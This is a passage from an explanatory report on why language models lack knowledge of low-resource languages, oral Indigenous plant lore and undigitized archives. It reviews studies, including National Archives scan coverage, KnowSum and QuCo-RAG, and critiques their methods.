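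Thoresen and Smart's result is the more believable one about language skill, because it agrees with the translation results and appears in all five models. But four languages are too few to establish a general rule, since someone could pick four out of 30 that show a steady rise even if the other 26 show no trend. Neither study shows whether thin records make models confabulate more, because Thoresen and Smart supplied the missing text, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did not measure how much text exists about the subjects of their questions.

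### The language of the question and the subject of the question

People often treat a language and its speakers as the same thing, but a question can be about any community in any language.

| | London | A small settlement in Greenland |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | "When was the Great Fire of London?" | "Who was the settlement's first teacher?" |
| Asked in Greenlandic | The question about the fire, in Greenlandic | The question about the teacher, in Greenlandic |

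A model asked about the fire in English should have no trouble. If the question is in Greenlandic, the model probably still has the date stored from English text, but it has to interpret the question and write a correct sentence in a language it has seldom seen. Asked about the teacher in English, it can write a perfect sentence but may have no name to put in it. Asking about the teacher in Greenlandic combines both problems. Sand asked about Setsuko's diary in English, and the diary was in Japanese, which accounts for 5.7% of Common Crawl's pages. The problem was that the diary was not online.

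The best text about a community may also be in another language. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, legal documents in Greenland are often in Danish, especially those from public authorities, although the courts can use both Danish and Greenlandic. A system that searched only Greenlandic pages could miss a Danish document about a Greenlander's case.

The right remedy depends on whether a model handles the language poorly or lacks information about the subject. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about London in English and 60% in Greenlandic, but only 20% and 15% of questions about the settlement. Translating the Greenlandic questions into English first could recover most of the lost accuracy on London. It would add at most five percentage points for the settlement, because the model needs documents that were missing from its training data.

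Few studies separate the effect of a question's language from the effect of the community it concerns. Curran and colleagues asked about the laws of Los Angeles, London and Sydney in English, so only the place varied. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) varied language and community together. They put 94 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to two versions of GPT-4 in 21 pairs of country and language. For example, they asked in Swahili how a citizen of Kenya would answer, then compared the model's answer with the average answer of the Kenyans who had taken the survey in Swahili.

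The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least online text as for those with the most. A language's share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation in errors for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for the newer GPT-4o. The questions in Swahili were the ones about Kenya, so these figures can't show whether the models had trouble with Swahili or knew too little about Kenya. Asking the same questions in English would have helped to separate these two explanations.

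The scoring also makes the correlation harder to interpret. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half that average. On a ten-point scale, a model could be almost four points off without making an error when the average was 8, but had to be less than one point off when it was 2. Countries with more low averages would therefore seem harder to predict. Kazemi and colleagues also excluded Mandarin Chinese, which had an unusually high error rate. Chinese has a lot of online text, so leaving it out probably strengthened the correlation.

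### When machine translation fills a small language's web

A language can also gain pages without gaining reliable text. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but its Wikipedia had attracted only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible, and one gave the population of Canada as 41. People had filled it with the output of experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, of tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense.

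The problem extends beyond Greenland. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* estimates that more than two thirds of the longer pages in the Wikipedia for Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, contain machine-translated passages. It argues that errors can compound when someone uses a poor translation tool to write an article, a crawler copies it, and developers train the next tool on it. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text for a language with few speakers, so little other text is available to correct the errors.

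Badly translated pages affect a language's data more when the language has little text online. Fijian has about 0.0001% of Common Crawl's pages, or around 2,200 in a crawl of 2.16 billion. Adding 1,000 badly translated pages would make nearly a third of its text unreliable. In English, the same number of bad pages would be about one in 900,000.

A model that learned Canada's population from the Greenlandic article would be repeating an earlier program's error rather than confabulating, because its answer would have a source in the digitized record. Bad grammar may be harder to remove than bad facts. Burkert and colleagues asked models whether sentences in 30 languages contained mistakes, and the best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models were more likely to accept an ungrammatical sentence than to reject a correct one. The linguists had chosen sentences that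 fooled earlier models, so more obvious mistakes may be easier to catch. Even so, a developer who relied on a model to clean up a small language's text would probably miss many errors.

Nobody has yet measured how much a small Wikipedia's machine-translated pages worsen a new model. That would require training one model with the pages and another without them. The narrowing gap in translation quality is evidence against a general downward spiral, but the 30 languages Burkert and colleagues studied do not include Greenlandic or Inuktitut, where the risk is greatest. Better translation tools should also produce less nonsense for people to post.

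Machine-made pages also distort measures of how well a language is recorded. Khanna and Li's digitality score counts Wikipedia articles regardless of whether anyone can understand them, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used the number of articles as one of their two measures of a language's resources. They based their questions only on long articles with a history of collaborative editing, which should exclude most pages pasted from a translation tool. But a Wikipedia with only one or two native contributors would have few articles that qualify, so the languages with the least reliable text are also the hardest to include in such a test.

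## Medicinal plant knowledge that was never written down

Even a reliable Wikipedia in every language would leave out what people teach only by word of mouth. Medicinal plants are a useful example because ethnobotanists, who study how people use plants, have asked healers about them for centuries and published many of the answers. Those publications are a partial list of knowledge that is otherwise mostly oral.

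### How researchers counted 12,495 uses

*Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte, PNAS, 2021) analysed 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species, associated with 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75% of the uses were known in only one language, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*. Mongabay's *Extinction of indigenous languages leads to loss of exclusive knowledge* puts the figure for northwest Amazonia at 91%.

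The researchers sorted uses into 20 broad medical categories, such as the digestive system or dental health. If speakers of one language use a plant for toothache and speakers of another use it for bleeding gums, the knowledge counts as shared because both uses fall under dental health. Pesquisa FAPESP's *A neglected threat to ethnobotany* explains that the researchers therefore consider their estimate of unique knowledge conservative.

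Incomplete records can make shared plant knowledge look unique to one language. Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries* defines a unique use as one cited for a single Indigenous language. Speakers of another language may know the same use without any ethnobotanist having recorded it. For example, two peoples might use many of the same plants for fever, with each use having an independent 50% chance of being recorded for each people. The literature would then attribute 25% of these uses to both peoples, 50% to only one and 25% to neither. Two thirds of the recorded uses would look unique, although both peoples share them all.

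A remedy "known in one language" may be written down only in another. Ethnobotanists often publish in English, Spanish or Portuguese, so a model could learn about a remedy known only to speakers of Ticuna, an Amazonian language, without having seen a word of Ticuna.

Plant knowledge and language do not always disappear together. Linguists told *Pesquisa FAPESP* and *Popular Science* that some peoples kept their practices after losing their language, while others still speak the language but stopped using the plants because the village now has a clinic. In Papua New Guinea, however, *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that students' skill in their Indigenous language closely predicted how much they knew about plant uses.

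### Uses that nobody has recorded

All 12,495 uses come from written ethnobotany, so the study does not measure how much knowledge is unwritten. Its counts still allow a rough estimate of how many uses another language might add, by the same reasoning as the Good–Turing estimate. About 9,400 of the uses are unique to one of the 236 languages, or roughly 40 per language, so documenting another language equally well should add about 40 new ones. The true number could be quite different if ethnobotanists began with the peoples who used the most plants or were easiest to reach.

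A larger study of Amazonia shows how uneven the written record is. Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026), in *The forest of knowledge under global change*, compiled 90,536 reports of plant uses of all kinds from 700 works published between 1504 and 2023. They found no information on about half of Amazonia's 400 Indigenous groups. Five groups accounted for 47% of the reports, and Ecuador had almost twice as many reports as Brazil.

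They associated 74% of uses with a single culture, but this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 75%. It includes food and other uses. They also defined a use more narrowly, by including the plant part, which makes two cultures less likely to match. One such use is the entire leaf of *Clusia schultesii* as a medicine for the skin.

Some knowledge has been recorded but not published. According to Popular Science, a linguist at Berkeley inherited the audio recordings, field diaries and notes that the anthropologist Gerald Weiss made in Amazonia. Such a collection could be scanned and transcribed. Where knowledge exists only in healers' memories, someone would first have to interview them.

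Oral knowledge can also last a long time. *Time Travel Within the History of Ethnobotany* (Kalle and Sõukand, 2026) describes a comparison of modern Berber plant use with a thirteenth-century Arabic text. The botanist Wendy Applequist could identify 38 plants that the text associated with Berbers, and 28 of them are still in use.

### Dennison's argument that AI favours dominant knowledge

Deepak Varuvel Dennison, a doctoral researcher at Cornell University, used the 2021 plant study in *Holes in the web* (Aeon, 2025), an essay about what AI leaves out. Dennison argues that generative AI inherits the web's gaps and also favours ideas that are already common, which its output then makes more common.

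The essay's evidence of missing knowledge comes mainly from interviews in India. An architect who revives traditional building methods told Dennison about missing the chance to learn to make a type of limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew how had died. In Bengaluru, people restoring the city's lakes consult elders of the Neeruganti community, which once managed the water. The elders' knowledge is oral and mostly absent from digital sources.

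These are good examples of undigitized knowledge, though the plant study is weaker because every use it counted is in print. The essay reports no test of a model's answers about the bricks or the lakes. Dennison "would be surprised" if an AI tutor used in the region's schools had the Neeruganti elders' knowledge. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the tutor's answers would acknowledge the gap or be made up.

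Dennison explains models' preference for common ideas as "mode amplification". If 60% of the training text about favourite foods mentions pizza, 30% pasta and 10% biriyani, a model asked 100 times may answer pizza more than 60 times. Dennison attributes this to training models to predict the most probable next token. But that training alone should produce about 60 pizza answers, because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data.

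The way a program chooses among the model's predictions can produce the excess. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table applies this to Dennison's example.

| Answer | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | Always choosing the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| Pasta | 30% | 20% | 0% |
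| Biriyani | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Later training on human preferences, which Dennison also discusses, can have a similar effect. Amplification therefore results partly from choices that developers could change. Changing them would help with biriyani but not with the bricks, because a different temperature cannot recover a recipe that appears nowhere in the training data.

Dennison also warns of a feedback loop in which models learn from AI-written pages and rare ideas fade further. This is a prediction, and the essay does not measure how much has already been lost.

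The clearest evidence about a working system comes from a chatbot that gives farming advice to more than 8 million people in Asia and Africa. One of its senior leaders told Dennison that it leaves out local practices that the research literature does not document, even though they may be effective. Relying on recognised sources is easier to defend if the advice goes wrong. The developers made this choice when they selected the chatbot's databases, so better recall in the underlying model would not change what the chatbot leaves out.

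Writing a practice down may not be enough to get it into such a system. The Indian nonprofit SEVA has documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming and animal husbandry. Its founder told Dennison that funders want the practices scientifically validated first, but universities have little incentive to do this and sometimes suggest that SEVA pay for it.

### Few tests of oral and Indigenous knowledge

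No one seems to have published a test of how accurately models recall the plant uses of particular Indigenous peoples. The closest experiments concern storytelling, better-documented medicine, or texts that researchers gave to the model.

*ShennongAlpha* describes a test of GPT-4o with answers that could not have been in its training data. The developers created new identification codes for natural medicinal materials, then asked the model 4,000 questions, such as what the code for Ma-huang (ephedra) was. It answered none correctly. In the paper's example, GPT-4o gives NMM0001722 when the code is NMM-0006. This resembles Gemini's invented will references, but the 0% accuracy does not measure how often the model declined to answer. The codes are also arbitrary labels for materials that Chinese medicine has documented extensively.

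Models also make errors about well-documented herbs. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* compared nine general models available in April 2025 with a system that retrieved information on herbs and supplements for cancer patients. The general models answered 7 to 16 of 26 cases correctly, and the retrieval system answered 24 correctly. Retrieval worked well here because experts had already written a guide to each herb.

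The most informative results on oral traditions come from TALES, a study that Rathore (2026) summarizes in *Which India Survives Translation?*. In the study, 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions reviewed 540 AI-written stories about Indian cultural identities and found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of them. Yet when asked directly about the same cultural content, models answered correctly about 77% of the time in English and 60% in Indian languages. Evidently, they could correctly answer questions about much of what they got wrong in the stories. This supports Dennison's claim that common patterns displace rarer ones, but it is evidence against missing text as the cause of most of these errors.

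In a smaller test, Rathore had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 texts based on the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared it with authentic passages in English translation. On average, the texts were closer to their own tradition (similarity of 0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56).

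Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali gave much lower scores than English prompts. For the Bengali tales, the similarity score fell from 0.67 to 0.39. The lower scores are only weak evidence that the stories were less faithful, because the comparison software was trained mainly on English. If a model replied in Bengali, even a perfect retelling could have scored badly. All three traditions have published English translations, so the test does not cover stories that exist only in speech.

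A model can change a story even when the story was probably in its training data. Rettberg (2026), in *LLMs are metaphor machines*, discusses AI versions of a Norwegian folk tale whose original tellings strongly imply sexual violence. The models left this out and exaggerated the cannibalism. Rettberg attributes such omissions to the removal of offensive material from training data and to later training that teaches models to avoid certain subjects.

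Other studies supply the cultural information, so they test reading or reasoning rather than recall. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) presented five models with practical situations involving little-documented Indian traditions and checked whether the responses took those traditions into account. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and asked them to identify features such as dancing or the ritual's purpose. Average scores, which reflect both missed features and false detections, ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 out of 1. A single expert had coded most of the features, so some disagreements may not have been errors by the models. Even so, a model that retrieves an ethnographer's account may misinterpret it.

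AI may also be contaminating the record that such tests would use to check answers. Kalle and Sõukand, who edit research on historical plant use, have received papers that cite articles that never existed. They now consider sources printed or archived before the spread of AI more reliable.

### Why SimpleQA cannot measure this gap

Standard tests of factual knowledge are poorly suited to oral traditions. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each of which must have "a single, indisputable answer" that does not change over time. This makes grading easy, but healers may disagree about a remedy or vary it with the patient and season, and there may be no document to settle which answer is right.

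In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited every question and found 362 about the Global South, a broad term for poorer regions that covers most of Africa, Latin America and Asia. Of these, 128 were about Colombia, and 117 of those, all written by one contributor, asked when a municipality was founded.

| Group of questions | Number | Share of SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| All Global South | 362 | 8.4% |
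| Colombia | 128 | 3.0% |
| Founding dates of Colombian municipalities | 117 | 2.7% |
| Global South without Colombia | 234 | 5.4% |

The founding dates make up almost a third of the Global South questions, so they could badly distort a regional score. A model that answered 10% of them and 50% of the other Global South questions correctly would score 37% for the region. A low score on the dates would be unsurprising, since Li found that models are unusually bad at the founding years of towns.

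These questions test the long tail, because few documents give the founding date of a small municipality, although each date is in some written source. SimpleQA can therefore measure how well a model handles rare facts, but not how it responds to questions about knowledge that no document contains. Zahra and colleagues use Sonsón as an example. Its official founding date fits the format, while histories of the place before it became a municipality do not. The researchers say that the single-answer rule favours certain knowledge, but that this does not prove SimpleQA systematically excludes the rest.

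Their counts are more reliable than their ratings of cultural bias. Two people rated a sample of 52 questions, and even after discussing their disagreements, they agreed less than expected by chance on whether a question left out the Global South or framed it in colonial terms. Agreement was much better on whether a question excluded oral knowledge. The researchers also wrote 50 alternative questions, which scored better on their own scale. This shows that the scale can tell the two sets apart, but not how models would answer either one.

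A more direct test could use the Amazonian database. Researchers could ask language models about plant uses that appear in many publications, uses that appear in only one, and uses that healers know but nobody has published. They would count correct answers, inventions and abstentions separately. A healer would have to check the answers about unpublished uses, and the researchers would have to keep those answers offline so that web crawlers could not collect them.

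### Reasons not to digitize

A healer might have good reasons to refuse to take part in such a test, since communities may regard some knowledge as sacred and restrict who can learn it. Cámara-Leret told Pesquisa FAPESP that in northwest Amazonia, people training to be healers spend years isolated in the forest by day and sitting with their elders at night. They learn the plants' names and uses together with myths and the plants' relationships to other beings. If the uses were published on a web page, anyone could read them without the training or the obligations that go with it.

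Past persecution also gives people reason to be cautious about sharing medicinal knowledge. South Africa long outlawed traditional medicine, and carrying herbs was illegal. Nokwanda Makunga, a plant biologist at Stellenbosch University, told Popular Science that people do not always share this knowledge with those who do not speak their language.

Other knowledge has commercial value. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an international treaty, companies and researchers are expected to obtain informed consent and agree on terms before using genetic resources or the traditional knowledge associated with them. *Rethinking Nature's Pharmacy* gives the example of kratom, a plant long used in Southeast Asia that companies now sell worldwide, largely outside any such agreement. A community that publishes a remedy loses much of its bargaining power, because a company can read the description without asking.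 Deleting the page later does not remove what a language model has already learned from it.

Publishing can still benefit a community. Cámara-Leret and colleagues released their data openly partly because communities struggle to find research about their own plants, which is scattered across hundreds of publications. Communities could also use published records to revive a practice or challenge a company that claims to have discovered it. Whether to publish may depend on the remedy as well as the community.

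*Traditional knowledge on health* recommends databases overseen by Indigenous peoples and local communities, along with government rules requiring developers to disclose their training data. Such a database could let a chatbot retrieve some entries while keeping others private. *IKTRACE* (2026), a system for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, uses only publicly available literature, and experts review what it extracts. But public availability does not prove consent. The Amazonian database, for example, draws on books from as early as the sixteenth century, long before modern consent rules.

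Disclosing only part of a remedy has its own risk. The database's entry for *Clusia schultesii* gives the plant part and the type of ailment, but not the dose or preparation. Makunga warns that details such as when to harvest a plant are easily lost. A model that has learned only the entry could fill in the missing details from better-known remedies, and a user might then take a dose the model made up.

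## Mapping what the US National Archives has not scanned

Archivists know roughly how much paper they hold, whereas nobody can count the plant uses that healers have kept to themselves. The US National Archives, which keeps the permanent records of the federal government, held 13.5 billion pieces of paper in April 2026. Its online catalogue had 500,406,333 digitized pages, about 3.7% of that number. The Archives also publishes figures for each part of the government, so anyone can see where the unscanned paper is.

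### How the archive estimates its coverage

The archive divides its holdings into numbered record groups, most of which contain the records of one agency. The National Archives' *Record Group Explorer*, an online chart, estimates how much of each group is online:

share online = scans in the catalogue / (cubic feet of paper × 2,500)

The National Archives estimates its page count by measuring the volume of paper and assuming 2,500 pages per cubic foot. In April 2026, it had 462,469,885 scans for about 12.25 billion pages, or 3.78%. Both totals are lower than the archive's overall figures, probably because it counts presidential libraries and donated collections separately. For one presidential library, it lists 39,919 scans for an estimated 57.7 million pages, or 0.07%.

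The figure of 2,500 pages is a rough average. The main page attributes it to the capacity of a federal records box, while the page for *Record Group 94* attributes it to a different kind of box. The share online would be 4.7% if the true average were 2,000 pages and 3.1% if it were 3,000. The number of scans is also approximate, because the software counts files and a file can contain several pages.

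Some entries in the full table, the National Archives' *Record Group Explorer Data*, are clearly not estimates of this kind. The records of the Spanish governors of Puerto Rico have 9,747 scans and 9,747 estimated pages, so somebody probably entered the number of scans as the number of pages. The US Sentencing Commission's records have 21,932 scans but zero estimated pages.

### Immigration files and railroad pensions

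Coverage varies enormously between record groups.

| Record group | Scans online | Estimated pages | Share online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Naturalization Service | 48.1 million | 51.6 million | 93% |
| Selective Service System (military draft) | 60.9 million | 91.2 million | 67% |
| Bureau of the Census | 24.6 million | 38.3 million | 64% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 21.0 million | 323.6 million | 6.5% |
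| Bureau of Indian Affairs | 6.3 million | 188.2 million | 3.3% |
| US Citizenship and Immigration Services | 2,671 | 45.1 million | 0.01% |
| Railroad Retirement Board | 206 | 174.2 million | 0.0001% |

Subject alone does not explain the differences. Citizenship and Immigration Services took over much of the older immigration agency's work in 2003, yet almost none of its paper records are online. Its files may be about people who are still alive or died recently, which would make privacy a bigger obstacle.

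Demand from family historians also affects what gets scanned. In November 2026, the National Genealogical Society's *Preserve the Pensions Project to Digitize War of 1812 Pension Files* (2026) announced that the scanning was complete. Those files belong to the Veterans Affairs group, so a group with low coverage overall can contain a fully scanned series. But family historians presumably also want railroad pension files, so demand can't be the only factor.

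Scanning has accelerated. According to the National Archives' *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*, the number of digitized pages online rose from 150 million in 2021 to 455 million in 2025, with 129 million added in 2025 alone. At that pace, the existing backlog would take about a century to scan. The archive also took in 88,498 cubic feet of physical records in 2024, or about 221 million pages at the usual number of pages per cubic foot. The percentage of pages online can therefore rise while the number of unscanned pages also rises.

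A scanned page must also be converted from an image to text. The archive reports that 88% of its digitized pages in PDF files have had optical character recognition, but that figure does not measure how accurate the text is or how much of it a crawler has copied.

### Why European surveys give much higher figures

Surveys suggest that European museums, libraries and archives have digitized a far larger share of their physical collections. *NUMERIC*, an early study, put the share at about 19%. Its successor, the ENUMERATE surveys, found about 20% in 2012, according to Ranft's *State of digitisation in Europe's cultural heritage institutions*. *Report on ENUMERATE Core Survey 4* (Nauta, van den Heuvel and Teunisse, 2017) gives a figure of 22% by 2017.

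Different institutions answered each time, so the small rise is not evidence of slow progress. Total responses fell from 1,950 to 983. Responses from Germany fell from 227 to 29, while Poland's rose from 58 to 114.

The 22% is also an average of institutions' own estimates, with each institution counting equally. Suppose a museum has photographed 50% of its 1,000 objects, a library has scanned 15% of its 100,000 books and an archive has scanned 1% of its 100 million pages. The average of those invented percentages is 22%, but the three institutions have digitized only about 1% of their items. That 1% is also hard to interpret, because a coin, a 300-page book and a sheet of paper each count as one item.

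Nauta and colleagues warn that the true European share is probably lower than 22% and that their data cannot determine it. The median institution had digitized only 10%. Institutions reported that, on average, only 36% of their digital collections were online for general use. The American figure of 3.8% counts pages in an online catalogue, so comparing it with the 22% does not show that Europe is ahead.

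Newer data do not give a better percentage. The European Commission's *The Future of Europe's Past* (2025) covers November 2021 to November 2023. Sixteen member states supplied information on what they had digitized or put online, while ten had no data or no central record. The figures can't be added into one total because they use different units. Spain reported 30.5 million objects, while Estonia listed pages, photographs, hours of film and artefacts. Flanders reported 630,000 pages and 180,000 glass photographic plates, and estimated that its largest archives still had 18 million pages to digitize. The Commission concludes that the EU's digitization targets are far out of reach, but those targets are for 3D scans of monuments and sites, not text.

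### A method for finding blind spots

Researchers can extend the archive's calculation to any body of knowledge that has an independent list, such as a bibliography of 1830s novels. For printed government documents, that list could be the more than 1.2 million catalogue records for federal publications from 1895 to 1976 that the US Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2026) opened in July 2026. An archive's own catalogue may be incomplete. According to the National Archives' *95%* (2016), its online catalogue described 19% of its holdings in 2003 and 95% by 2016, so a researcher using it in 2003 would have overlooked about four fifths of them.

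The researcher then divides the list into cells by language, era, place and type of record. Small cells give more detail, but ten languages, five eras, ten places and four types make 2,000 cells. A more practical approach is to start with large cells and split those where coverage varies most, such as the Veterans Affairs group.

For each cell, the researcher counts how many items survive in a library or archive, how many of those have been scanned, how many scans have readable text, and how many of those texts are in the training corpus. Searching the corpus for a distinctive phrase from the document is better than searching for its title, which may only turn up a review or a catalogue entry. If the developer has not disclosed the corpus, the researcher has to use an open one as a proxy.

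Finally, the researcher questions a model about a random sample of documents from each cell. The researcher reads the unscanned documents on paper and counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. With 100 questions per cell, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical bibliography lists 10,000 pamphlets from a country with a majority language and a minority language. All figures in this example are invented.

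| Cell | Listed | Held by a library | Scanned | Readable text | In the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority language, 1800s | 4,000 | 3,600 | 2,880 | 2,592 | 1,296 (32%) |
| Majority language, 1900s | 4,000 | 3,800 | 760 | 722 | 361 (9%) |
| Minority language, 1800s | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 20 (2%) |
| Minority language, 1900s | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 72 | 36 (4%) |

Overall coverage is 17%, which is not close to the coverage in any single cell. Coverage of the minority language is similar in both centuries, but for different reasons. Libraries hold only 400 of the pamphlets from the 1800s, and software can read only a fifth of the scans. Better text recognition could make another 160 readable without new scanning. For the 1900s, libraries hold 900 pamphlets but have scanned only 90, so the main need is scanning and perhaps permission from copyright holders.

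The researcher now asks a model 100 questions about surviving pamphlets in each cell.

| Cell | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority language, 1800s | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Majority language, 1900s | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Minority language, 1800s | 8 | 72 | 20 |
| Minority language, 1900s | 10 | 25 | 65 |

The model has about equally little information on the two groups of minority-language pamphlets, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers about the older ones. No one could have predicted this difference from the coverage table. This may be because the older pamphlets resemble famous ones in the majority language, so the model has more material to use in its wrong answers.

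To test whether missing text causes the errors, the researcher also needs a control group of pamphlets that are in the corpus. A random sample of 100 surviving minority-language pamphlets from the 1800s would include only about five of these, so it would be better to ask the model about all 20. If it does no better on those than on the missing ones, adding more pamphlets to the corpus may not help much.

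The 600 pamphlets that no library holds are also useful, even though nobody can write an answer key for them. If no other source describes their contents, a model that summarizes one in detail must be confabulating.

### Probing models on hundreds of thousands of facts

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) carried out the questioning step on a much larger scale. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and divided them into 13 subjects and ten levels of popularity. Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered a question about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. The researchers counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of its valid answers were right.

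Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Even among the most popular tenth, at least 58% were unknown for every model.

Their results suggest ways to reduce the work of mapping. Of the facts a model got wrong on a single attempt, 91 to 97% proved unknown over the full set of eight. A researcher can therefore ask every question once and repeat only those the model answers correctly. A map made with one model works as a first draft for another, since 76 to 99% of the facts unknown to one were also unknown to a model from a different family.

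But chance would produce much of that agreement, because most facts were unknown to every model. If two unrelated models each failed on a random 85% of facts, 74% of the facts that either model missed would be unknown to both. The observed overlap was 75 to 91%, which Aijaz and colleagues calculate is 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce. The overlap in known facts was smaller, but it was 5 to 12 times what chance would produce.

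Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models share a gap in their training text. But every fact they tested came from Wikipedia, which developers routinely include in training data. A model that fails a question eight times may also still have stored the fact, as Calderon and colleagues showed by testing storage and recall separately. The questions can show which facts a model fails to recall, but only a search of the training corpus can show whether the text was missing.

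*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) uses another approach, repeatedly selecting the questions most likely to expose new errors. This finds many errors for a fixed number of questions, but it would not give an unbiased estimate of a cell's error rate because the questions are not a random sample.

### Estimating knowledge that a model has not yet produced

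Statistical estimators seem to offer a way to measure a model's knowledge without asking about every item on a list. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) present one such method, KnowSum, in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, removed names they could not verify, merged duplicates and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used an extension of Good–Turing estimation to predict how many more theorems would appear if they kept asking.

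Suppose a model names a particular theorem λ times on average in one round of questions, and that the number of times follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events. The probability that the theorem is missing from the first round but appears in an equally large second round is

e^−λ(1 − e^−λ) = P(1) − P(2) + P(3) − …

Here P(*s*) is the probability that the theorem appears exactly *s* times in a round. Summing this over all theorems gives *n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − … as the expected number of new ones, where *n*ₛ is the number of theorems seen exactly *s* times. For example, if 300 theorems appeared once, 120 twice, 60 three times, 30 four times and none more often, a second round should produce about 300 − 120 + 60 − 30 = 210 new ones.

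KnowSum extrapolates much further, to 100 times as many additional questions. The formula then becomes 100*n*₁ − 10,000*n*₂ + 1,000,000*n*₃ − …, so one extra theorem in *n*₃ would change the estimate by a million. The method therefore shrinks the weights and ignores theorems seen more than a few times. With a typical setting, the first three weights become about 7.7, −26 and 52.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
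|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

KnowSum seems to measure the variety of a model's answers to one prompt more than the model's total knowledge. Li and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method ranks ChatGPT-4o above ChatGPT-3.5, although ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems. But the method's estimate of theorem knowledge is also more than six times as high for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. Claude probably kept naming the same famous theorems. Changing the prompt or the temperature also changed the estimates.

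Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding some of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extended beyond the visible data by at most three times its size, not 100 times.

KnowSum still needs lists. A theorem counted as real only if it appeared in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, so a real theorem missing from all three would count as a hallucination. When a list is available, asking a model about a random sample of its items is a more direct test. It also shows which subjects the model doesn't know, while KnowSum gives only a total.

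### Gaps that no list can reveal

Comparing two lists can sometimes show that both are incomplete. Suppose one bibliography has 800 pamphlets, another has 600, and 480 appear in both. The second includes 60% of the first list's pamphlets. If it is equally likely to include any pamphlet, its 600 entries are 60% of the true total, which is therefore 1,000. Together the lists contain 920 different pamphlets, so about 80 are missing from both.

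That estimate will be too low if the same pamphlets are hard for both compilers to find, which is likely for cheap or privately printed ones. Pamphlets that neither compiler could have found do not affect the calculation.

Even a complete catalogue covers only what an institution decided to keep. In 2023, US federal records centers disposed of more than 1.5 million cubic feet of records and transferred about 52,000 cubic feet of permanent records to the National Archives. At 2,500 pages per cubic foot, the discarded paper came to nearly 4 billion pages. Counts of the archive's holdings exclude these pages, though much of the material was probably routine.

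A page count is also a poor guide to what is in the boxes. The archive can estimate that about 174 million pages from the Railroad Retirement Board are offline, but it can't say how many people they mention or which facts appear nowhere else. Family papers such as Setsuko's diary may not be in any catalogue, and knowledge that people pass on only in speech leaves no item to list.

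## Using corpus counts to decide when a model should doubt itself

Mapping the unscanned record takes months, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds. It is faster to search the training corpus for the names in a question and in the model's answer. Models are more accurate about facts that many documents mention, so a low count should be a reason to doubt the answer. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves documents when these counts are low.

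### The two checks in QuCo-RAG

Retrieving after every sentence is slow and can bring in irrelevant text, so a system needs a way to tell when retrieval will help. Earlier systems mostly used signals from inside the model, such as a low probability for the next token. Min and colleagues argue that these signals fail when a model is confidently wrong. In their example, a model showed little uncertainty when it named the wrong film director, but high uncertainty about "II", which it was only copying from the question.

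QuCo-RAG uses corpus counts instead. Before the model answers, a small program lists the names in the question and looks up how often each one appears in the corpus. The system retrieves documents if the average is below 1,000:

(freq(*e*₁) + … + freq(*e*ₘ)) / *m* < 1,000

Here freq(*e*) is the number of times the name *e* appears, and *m* is the number of names.

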